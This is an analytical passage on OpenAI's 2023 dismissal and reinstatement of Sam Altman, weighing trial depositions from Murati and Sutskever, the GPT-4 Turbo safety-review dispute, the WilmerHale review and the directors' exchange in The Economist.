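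The Verge also spoke to a person familiar with the matter, who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. 9to5Mac pointed out that this was just one person. A week later, the news site The Messenger reported the same denial from two people familiar with the board's thinking. They added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written a letter, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

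The Verge's source may have been one of The Messenger's two, in which case the claim and the denial each rest on two unnamed people, so counting sources doesn't help much. The sources' motives are a little more informative. The directors were under heavy pressure to explain why they had dismissed Altman, and a frightening letter from their own researchers would have been an excellent explanation, so people close to the board had little reason to deny such a letter.

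Q* seems to have been a real project. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted a Reuters report from that year that Strawberry, an OpenAI effort to build models that could reason, was the current version of Q*. The day before his dismissal, Altman told an audience at an international summit that OpenAI had pushed forward "the frontier of discovery" in the previous couple of weeks, and Hetzner thought he might have meant Q*. It is believable, then, that some researchers were worried that autumn, but that does not show that they wrote to the board.

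### What the directors' evidence can establish

Toner has rejected the Reuters story under her own name. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Fortune (2026) reported that she testified at the 2026 trial that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. This is strong evidence that Q* did not prompt the dismissal, because she took part in the decision and gave the same account before and during the trial.

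It is weaker evidence about the letter, because a board can receive a warning and then dismiss its chief executive for other reasons. When Toner called the Reuters story "totally false", she presumably meant the letter too, but she could be certain only about what had reached her or come up among the directors. Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked alongside OpenAI's researchers, who could have given him a letter that no other director saw.

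The Reuters sources might also have been thinking of a different document. Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Someone who had heard only that a senior researcher had written to the directors could have confused the two, although there is no evidence that this happened.

A copy of the letter would show that researchers wrote it, but not that they sent it. An email in a director's inbox or a director's admission would settle that. Proving that no letter arrived is much harder, because the researchers could have used the work or private address of any of six directors, or handed over a paper copy. Each director would have to search, and the public would have to believe all six. Sworn answers from all of them about whether they received any message from staff about Q* would come close to settling the question.

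One official address for concerns to the board, with a log that OpenAI's management could not edit, would have made it much easier to establish whether the staff letter reached the directors. Labenz could also have written to them without first describing GPT-4 to his friends. Staff might still have gone to a director privately, so an empty log would not have ruled out a warning. But researchers who used the address could have shown that their letter arrived, and the directors would have had some evidence if it did not.

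## GPT-4 Turbo and the memo that went around the chief executive

By Mira Murati's account, Altman told her in 2023 that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, did not need to go before the deployment safety board (DSB). Murati was chief technology officer and managed the safety teams as well as research, engineering and product, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. She checked Altman's claim, concluded that it was untrue and gave her screenshots about the episode to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He put them in a memo to the three independent directors, who joined him in dismissing Altman that November.

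### What Murati learned from the lawyer

The jury in Musk v. Altman watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had told the truth about the legal department, and she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). After speaking with Altman, she had gone to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel, its most senior lawyer. She found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

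This was a sensible response whoever was right. OpenAI would have lost some time on the review if Kwon had cleared the model, but if he hadn't, skipping the review could have broken the procedure OpenAI shared with Microsoft. According to Murati's evidence, the DSB did examine GPT-4 Turbo, whereas it seems not to have examined the model tested in India before that test.

But the safeguard worked only because she doubted Altman's account of the legal advice and was senior enough to ask the lawyer herself. Someone who believed him would have had no reason to send the model for review or mention it to a director.

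McCauley similarly said in her deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* places that launch in India, but McCauley or the reporter seems to have confused it with Microsoft's 2022 test, which took place before OpenAI had announced even the original GPT-4. McCauley's testimony adds little on this point, because she presumably learned of the claim from Murati or Sutskever's memo.

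### Altman's answer under oath

Altman testified on 12 May but does not appear to have given his own version of the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. Molo, Musk's lawyer, said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters afterwards that Musk's case was "character assassination", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

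A misunderstanding could explain what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Kwon may have answered a general question from Altman and a more exact one from Murati, or changed his mind between the two conversations. People could also honestly disagree about whether an updated GPT-4 had crossed one of the DSB's capability thresholds. Murati mildly described the difference between the two men as a "misalignment".

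Her account still has better support than his. She made a specific claim that Kwon could contradict, and Altman answered it only with a general denial. Sutskever's memo from autumn 2023 has a section on the episode, and every screenshot in it came from her, so she was already making the complaint when Altman was her boss. She therefore did not invent it for the trial, and she did not yet run Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and his account of what he told each of them, or any written advice from the legal department, would settle most of what remains uncertain.

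### How the complaints reached the directors

Murati had already tried complaining to Altman directly. A document of hers dated 30 September 2022 lists her objections to his management, and she apparently shared it with him, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing churn, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She asked him to bring his worries to her directly, because "I don't want to find out from others". She also recorded his view that, for a target of $100 million in revenue, it "didn't matter how we got to this number". None of the passages Field quotes are about model safety.

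In a deposition on 1 October 2025, reproduced in part in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

Sutskever was a director throughout this period and could have sent the board a memo at any point that year, whereas Labenz had needed friends to find him a single director. Sutskever held back because he did not trust what a majority of the board would do with a memo. The three independent directors therefore went for months without the views of the best-informed person on their board.

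When Sutskever did speak, he confided his concerns to Toner, who testified that this was a starting point for the dismissal, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Sutskever said he had dealt with her and McCauley only infrequently in 2023. He also thought that the paper in which Toner praised Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he told Altman or others that he supported asking her to leave the board. It is unclear whether he said so before or after he confided in her. Either way, it is hard to see him as an ally of Toner's looking for a pretext to dismiss Altman.

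In her 2024 interview, Toner described complaints from two executives she did not name, evidently Murati and Sutskever. At the trial she said their concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes testimony in which she also gave "his manipulation of board processes" as a reason for Altman's dismissal.

After some discussions with Sutskever, the independent directors wanted evidence. He recalled being asked whether he had screenshots, most likely by D'Angelo, though it might have been all three of them. The request was reasonable, since talk alone would have been a poor basis for dismissing anyone. However, Sutskever understood the task as collecting "supporting screenshots". He had already told the directors what he thought of Altman, and he gathered material that backed up his view. None of the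 directors seems to have asked anyone to look for evidence against it.

### The 52-page memo

On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He testified that he wanted the directors to know this and that he thought the appropriate action was "Termination".

The GPT-4 Turbo episode, the part of the memo most plainly connected to safety, appears near the front in a section Sutskever headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Most of the other sections that came up in the deposition concerned how Altman treated colleagues. In one, Sutskever described him as setting Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In another, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of her brother Dario, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman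 fired. A third covered what Sutskever called subtle retaliation against Murati for her feedback, and included a screenshot of her review of Altman. McCauley remembered receiving "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and lies.

Sutskever sent the memo to only three board members, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He left Altman out because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. Asked what he feared a leak would lead to, he said only that it was "a generalized concern". He also wrote and sent a similar memo about Brockman. His lawyers have a copy, but Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the deposition that they had not received it.

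Sutskever's worry about Altman was realistic in one respect, regardless of Altman's character. Removing Altman took the votes of Sutskever and all three independent directors, so if Altman had won over any one of them, the board would have split three to three. He would have had every right to argue his case to them, and a few persuasive phone calls might have been enough to stop the process without retaliating against anyone.

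Sending the memo as a disappearing email is harder to defend than leaving Altman out. It gave some protection against leaks, but it may have made it hard for a director to reread a passage before voting or show it to a lawyer. Someone kept a copy of the memo on Altman, and it became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit. Without that copy, the public might now be arguing about what the memo said, as it does about the Q* letter.

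### The cross-examination

During the deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took Sutskever through particular claims in the memo and asked how he knew what he had written. He had already told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" and that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Someone he could have asked, but did not |
|---|---|---|
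| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB | Murati | Jason Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, a colleague | Brad Lightcap |
| Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Greg Brockman |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati's screenshots, at least in part | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
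| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own experience, at least in part | Eddy did not ask |

Sutskever said that he had fully believed Murati, and that it "didn't occur to me" to speak to the others. The claim about Y Combinator had passed through two people before he wrote it down. Eddy asked him whether he had seen the conflicting statements to himself and Jakub as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever did not answer. A manager who tells two people different things may be lying or may be avoiding a decision. Sutskever knew more about this episode than about most of the others.

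At several points in the memo, he suggested that the directors might want to talk to particular people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had spoken to McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching any of the people he named, though the three independent directors may have made enquiries he never heard of.

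Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and Sutskever said he didn't know. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was only second-hand. Eddy then asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, and called it "an invitation for further investigation".

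These answers do not show that anything in the memo was false. Murati's later sworn account of GPT-4 Turbo supports what Sutskever wrote in the section's heading. She also said the model did go through review, which answered the question he couldn't. Eddy's questions did more to weaken the impression a reader might get that the 52 pages of exhibits were many independent pieces of evidence. The exhibits were largely one executive's file on her boss, with a second executive's commentary.

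The screenshots are more credible than the commentary, because a screenshot of a message Altman wrote is first-hand evidence of what he wrote, whoever passed it on. But Murati could affect which messages the directors saw. A hostile or merely exasperated colleague tends to save the messages that annoyed her, so the directors would have needed the rest of the exchange, or an account from another participant, to know how typical those messages were.

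Sutskever's interests are a reason for some caution about his deposition too. He runs a newer AI company, Safe Superintelligence. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he said had grown since he left in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. That money gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI. Yet he stood by his 2023 view of Altman, and the admissions he made to Eddy were embarrassing mainly to himself.

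### What secrecy kept out

The secrecy worked as Sutskever wanted. The directors received the memo, considered it and voted, and Altman seems to have known nothing until they told him. He testified that it "felt like an incredible betrayal". The memo was delivered more successfully than Labenz's warning, which a director took back to the staff Labenz was complaining about.

Nearly everyone who could have confirmed or corrected the memo worked for Altman. Asking Kwon about his legal opinion, or Yoon about the meetings, would have risked Altman finding out. The memo therefore did not reach the people who knew whether it was right, because of the same fear that kept it from Altman.

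Toner testified that Murati's own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision, so they relied somewhat less on hearsay than the cross-examination might suggest. They had heard from Murati, the main source, as well as from Sutskever, and they could question her, and perhaps did. As far as the testimony goes, they lacked a second witness to the episodes she described, and Kwon was the obvious candidate for GPT-4 Turbo.

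The directors could have made some checks without revealing much. Toner or D'Angelo could have asked for the file on GPT-4 Turbo as a routine matter, as Toner had done with the earlier GPT-4 enhancements. The file would have shown whether and when the review took place, but not what Kwon had told Altman. To find that out, the directors' lawyers could have spoken to Kwon in confidence. A general counsel's client is the company, not its chief executive, so Kwon would have had a professional reason to keep the conversation private, though it might still have leaked.

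As far as the testimony shows, the directors also did not put the allegation to Altman before they voted. Toner's point that he could always supply an innocent explanation is a good reason not to confront him with only a suspicion, but a weaker one once the directors had Kwon's version to compare with his explanation. They might have asked him on the day of the vote, when it was too late for him to lobby anyone. He would then have had to say, in November 2023 and in front of witnesses, what he says the lawyers told him. Instead the question first came up in public more than two years later, and he answered it in general terms.

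Sutskever himself called the process "rushed", and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He was one of the four directors who ran it.

### The dismissal and the staff revolt

On 16 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, saying he had not been consistently candid but giving no example. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

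The board had put Murati, its main source, in charge of the company. She did not tell the staff what she had told the directors, which would have given their case a respected witness whom everyone at the company knew. Khaleej Times reported that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." She thought Murati had a pivotal role in legitimising the decision herself, and found her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

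Toner's frustration is understandable, but the directors had some responsibility for this. Murati had complained to them in private. Nothing in the testimony shows that she had agreed to repeat her complaints to the company, and the directors should have found out whether she would before they made her its head. Without her agreement they could hardly publish the GPT-4 Turbo episode, because staff would have guessed at once who had supplied it. They had no other witness, since nobody had gone to Kwon, Lightcap or the others, so they defended a serious decision with a sentence about candour.

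Murati's messages from that weekend show that the directors did give her their reasons. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, from Sunday evening into Monday morning. When he asked how things were going, she replied, "Directionally very bad", and told him the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She may have found the reasons inadequate, as her testimony suggests, or decided that the company could not survive without him. She also told Altman she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision. By then the directors were replacing her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

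More than 750 employees signed a letter asking for Altman's return and threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Murati, the source of the screenshots in the memo accusing Altman, signed first. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, also signed. He told the jury he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

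The letter is poor evidence that the signatories trusted Altman on safety. Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Although she shared the directors' worries, she had to weigh their unexplained accusation against the company's likely collapse, which she thought would be worse for safety.

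The directors weakened their case at a meeting with executives after the dismissal. The executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting it happen would be consistent with the mission. The charter's duty to humanity allows for that in principle, and Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought the answer at that point was definitely no. To persuade people that their employer's destruction was acceptable, Toner would have needed evidence of a grave danger, but the board mostly had evidence about Altman's honesty and management.

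Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever also described a proposal, made over the same weekend, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was very unhappy about the idea, and remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. The proposal came after the dismissal, Sutskever did not know which side had made the approach, and he opposed the merger although he had written the memo. Eddy's preceding question about Toner's past links to people around Anthropic might raise the suspicion that the dismissal was a means to a merger, but these facts do not support it.

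Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. He told the jury that he had been willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and its replacement was stable and "would work with me". Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. After Altman's return, lawyers from WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever for an outside review of the dismissal.

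Molo played the jury a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure". When Savitt questioned him again, Altman pointed out that the old board had, technically, fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are accurate, because the directors could remove him by a vote but needed the cooperation of the executives, the staff and Microsoft to make the removal last. Of these, only Murati and Sutskever had seen the evidence.

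### What Murati wanted

Murati agreed under oath that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. But she testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that her issue was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. She had wanted him to lead with clarity, stop undermining her work and stay as chief executive. Without him, she said, OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She added that he carried on in the same style after his return.

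That testimony helps OpenAI, because it means the memo's chief source did not think she was reporting a danger. It is also probably sincere, since her 2022 document was about priorities, pressure and being left out of conversations, and she wrote it long before she had any reason to distance herself from a failed dismissal.

But calling the GPT-4 Turbo episode a management problem does not make it harmless. If her account is right, Altman gave the head of his safety teams false information about whether a model needed a safety review. Murati saw this as one more case of Altman telling different people different things. A director who relied on the DSB to catch a dangerous release would have had reason to check every recent exemption, and nobody seems to have done that either.

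Sutskever wanted to use her screenshots to get Altman fired, while she says she wanted a better-run company with Altman still in charge. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo before he sent it, but he did not definitely remember doing so. If he did, she had a chance to object to how he was using her material; otherwise, she may not have learned of it until the directors offered her Altman's job.

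## The WilmerHale review of the dismissal

The directors who dismissed Altman seem never to have asked Jason Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI later hired to examine the dismissal, could have asked him. It had three months, the company's documents and access to its executives. OpenAI announced the end of the review on 8 March 2024 and published a summary of about 400 words. The summary contains nothing about GPT-4 Turbo or the deployment safety board (DSB), and no other example of what Altman had told the directors.

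### The special committee

When Altman returned in November 2023, he wrote to staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would be "overseeing an independent review of recent events". Taylor promised that an independent committee of the board would oversee the review. The special committee OpenAI named on 8 December consisted only of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving D'Angelo out, but he had voted for the dismissal and would have been reviewing his own decision. The committee interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

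Taylor and Summers were not directors during the disputed conversations or the dismissal. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and he had agreed to return only if the new directors would work with him. If the lawyers had reported that he must go, Taylor and Summers would have had to reopen the crisis that their appointment had just ended. But Altman thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for helping to reach the deal, so the two men were not simply his choice.

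OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about the review in his October 2025 deposition. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that to his knowledge he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He could not remember the name of the firm that had interviewed him. Asked whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation, he said he was "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not evaluate it either way.

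Sutskever's answer about the two men helps OpenAI a little, because he had accused Altman and had a chance to criticise the people who reviewed the accusation. But he had a financial interest in OpenAI, and he may have known little about the two men because he lost his board seat before they took theirs. His answer about the investigation supports neither side. He had written the main document against Altman, sat for an interview and stayed at the company until after the review ended, but he still could not judge how well the lawyers had done their work.

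### What the lawyers did

According to the summary in OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's termination as chief executive. The announcement does not include the committee's questions to the firm. The task as described was to explain a decision, but the lawyers also evaluated management and governance issues, including some that people had raised with the old board and others the lawyers identified themselves. Sutskever's memo was a 52-page collection of such issues, so they presumably read its section on GPT-4 Turbo and formed a view.

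WilmerHale's lawyers conducted "dozens of interviews" with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They also "evaluated various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not identify. This was a far larger effort than the old board had made, but the numbers do not show what the lawyers were looking for. They could have reviewed that many documents about why four directors lost patience with Altman without comparing what he said about the DSB with the DSB's own files.

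OpenAI wrote that "many" employees cooperated, which leaves open whether others refused, and it did not name the people interviewed. Toner and McCauley, two of the people who accused Altman of deceiving them, said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

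### The published findings

These are WilmerHale's findings as OpenAI reported them:

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cause of the dismissal | A "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman |
| What the decision did not arise from | Concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances", or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners |
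| The board's public statement of 17 November | It "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons |
| What the old board expected | That the dismissal would ease internal management problems; it did not foresee that it would destabilise the company |
| How the old board acted | On a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns |
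| The old board's authority | It acted within its "broad discretion" |
| Altman's conduct | It "did not mandate removal" |

The directors themselves concluded that Altman was fit to lead OpenAI, and that conclusion is not one of these findings. After reviewing the findings, the special committee recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and the board expressed "full confidence" in him and Brockman. Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Altman then rejoined the board.

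By the lawyers' standard, the old board was free to dismiss Altman or keep him. Conduct ranging from careless communication to dishonesty that a board might choose to forgive could be consistent with that finding. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), was broader than the finding, but the article's opening sentence more carefully described him as cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

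The old board had publicly announced that Altman was not consistently candid. OpenAI's wording of the finding about this statement supports only the conclusion that the lawyers accepted this as the directors' real reason for dismissing him, not that they agreed it was true. The finding still helps the old directors, because it counts against theories that candour was a cover story for something else, such as the Q* breakthrough or a plan to merge with Anthropic.

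Taylor went slightly beyond the written summary when he spoke to reporters. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), he described a breakdown of trust between the old board and "Sam and Greg", and said the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith". The summary describes a breakdown of trust with Altman alone and has no finding on good faith. It also has no finding on Brockman's conduct, although Sutskever had sent the directors a separate memo about him.

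OpenAI was much more specific about the old board's mistakes than about Altman's. Its summary of the review lists four faults in how the directors acted, and *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) led with this criticism. The criticism seems fair, and Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed. But the summary's only finding on Altman's conduct is that it did not require his removal, and OpenAI does not describe the conduct.

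### Safety as a cause and safety as a subject

OpenAI's statement that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, and not from concerns about product safety, doesn't show whether the directors received accurate information about safety. A board can lose trust in its chief executive because he gives it false information about safety reviews, even if it doesn't think any product is dangerous. The statement could therefore have been accurate even if WilmerHale had confirmed that Altman told the directors the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. OpenAI could also have published it if the lawyers had found that this never happened.

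The review's list of things that did not cause the dismissal includes OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to the board, which the directors had complained about.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, raised a similar objection after Taylor and Summers cited the review against Toner and McCauley in The Economist. He argued that the old board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate danger. Its stated reason was a lack of candour, and the review agreed that trust had broken down. In his view, pointing out that safety did not cause the dismissal therefore attacked a strawman. He added that candour matters to safety because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't do their job if OpenAI develops something dangerous.

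Marcus also inferred that Altman must have played some part in the breakdown, since OpenAI did not claim that the directors had imagined it. This inference is weaker, because trust can break down through misunderstanding, which is roughly Altman's own account, and a company that wants to end a public quarrel may avoid blaming its former directors. Marcus separates trust from safety too sharply, since Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes was about both.

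It is unfair to call the March announcement a strawman. Many people outside the board had believed that a frightening discovery had led to the dismissal, particularly after Reuters reported the Q* letter, and OpenAI had good reason to tell them otherwise. The criticism is fairer when someone uses the review's finding to answer Toner, who had said that the dismissal was about trust.

OpenAI's defenders have a better answer than the safety finding. The lawyers and the special committee saw evidence that Marcus had not, and D'Angelo also knew the accusations. He had received Sutskever's memo and voted to dismiss Altman, and he was still a director when Taylor announced a unanimous conclusion in Altman's favour. If the review had shown that Altman deliberately lied about safety approvals, D'Angelo would have been backing a man he had voted to remove, despite stronger evidence against him than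 before. This makes it less likely that the lawyers found something damning.

The board's decision in March 2024 to keep Altman does not show whether D'Angelo believed the accusations in the memo, because the directors were deciding who should run OpenAI from then on. D'Angelo had seen nearly all the staff threaten to leave over Altman's removal. He could have believed every accusation and still thought that a second dismissal would do more harm than keeping Altman under closer supervision.

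The reforms that OpenAI announced with the review are weak evidence of what the committee thought needed fixing. They included new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, including one on OpenAI's mission. The conflict policy may reflect the complaints about Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund. OpenAI's description of the reforms mentioned no requirement that management tell the directors about planned releases or the DSB's decisions, though the guidelines might have included one.

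### The review in court

OODA Loop reported that the lawyers submitted a report on the day of the announcement and that OpenAI did not publish it. In its account, OpenAI mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", so it is unclear how much the firm put in writing. The report was still not public as of February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026).

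That month Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the review out of the trial. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, and that jurors might defer to a prominent firm instead of weighing the facts. They also complained that OpenAI had disclosed only some of the material covered by legal privilege, which lets a client keep its lawyers' advice confidential. OpenAI denied wrongdoing in the case.

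In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted most of a request to limit evidence about the review. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but defence witnesses could not say that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the review to support its position, the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The order describes five exhibits, none of them a report by the lawyers: board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati.

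The judge did not rule that the review was biased or wrong, but her order left it largely untested at trial, which was the best opportunity to examine it through sworn testimony. The jury instead heard about the events from people who had taken part in them. As a result, outsiders know much more about GPT-4 Turbo from Murati's deposition than from the review, even though the reviewers could probably question everyone involved.

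### What outsiders would need to see

OpenAI had legitimate reasons not to publish everything from the review. Witnesses speak more freely in confidence, the documents probably contained trade secrets, and a company that discloses its lawyers' advice may lose the right to keep related advice private. Outsiders still need a list of the specific accusations with a finding on each, including "could not determine" where the evidence was insufficient, but they don't need the 30,000 documents.

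An account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode could take four sentences. The lawyers would state what Altman told Murati, what Kwon remembered telling each of them, when the model went to the DSB, and what any director heard about it at the time. They would then say whether Altman's version differed from Kwon's and, if so, whether Altman knew that his was wrong. A mistake and a lie call for different remedies, so a review that reported only the discrepancy would be incomplete. OpenAI could leave out the names of junior staff without weakening the account.

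Readers would also need the committee's questions to the firm, the number of people who declined an interview, and an explanation of what would have "mandated" removal, since a breach of contract, a broken law and a proven lie to the board are very different thresholds. WilmerHale should have signed the summary, or at least confirmed that it was fair, because the published version is the client's description of its lawyers' work.

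Even complete findings on the directors' complaints would cover only what the directors had already discovered, such as the India test, which they found out about for themselves. To look for other cases the board had not been told about, the lawyers would have had to list every release, outside test and DSB decision from 2022 and 2023, search the board's papers for each one, and publish how many were missing.

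## The exchange in The Economist between former and current directors

Toner and McCauley had told WilmerHale that nobody should accept deception and resistance to oversight. On 26 May 2024, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced the end of the firm's review, they published their complaint in The Economist. Taylor and Summers, who had overseen the review, replied in the same magazine on 30 May. The two pairs disagreed about Altman, but both said they wanted governments to regulate companies like OpenAI.

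### The former directors' case

Toner and McCauley had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). If any firm could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, they wrote, "it would have been OpenAI". In the deposition that the jury saw in 2026, McCauley said she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" because OpenAI was "oriented around its mission" and "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice reported.

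The former directors blamed Altman for the failure. They wrote that his "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had limited the board's ability to uphold the mission, and that they believed his conduct had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes that passage. The former directors added that senior leaders had told the board of "a toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that could amount to psychological abuse. They stood by the dismissal, which they saw as part of their duty to provide independent oversight.

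They also argued that events since they left, including Altman's return to the board and the resignations of senior safety staff, "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance". They complained that OpenAI had not shared WilmerHale's report inside or outside the company, or explained how it had reached its conclusion about Altman.

From this they concluded that, across the industry, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They therefore wanted governments to build "effective regulatory frameworks now". They conceded that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies and hold back competition. They wrote that lawmakers should act independently of the leading AI companies and guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who supervise it. They also warned of "moats", rules that protect established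 companies from newcomers.

The press accounts of the article contain no example of a safety process that Altman misreported. Without one, readers had to take the most serious charge on trust, and OpenAI could reply in equally general terms. Toner was a little more specific on the TED AI Show two days later, when she described what happened with ChatGPT.

### The current directors' reply

Taylor and Summers relied heavily on the scale of WilmerHale's review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they pointed out that Toner and McCauley had taken part in it. They then cited the review's finding that the dismissal did not arise from safety concerns.

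They also wrote that "in six months of nearly daily contact with the company", Altman had been "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and always collegial towards his managers. Their explanation about ChatGPT was much the same as Altman's.

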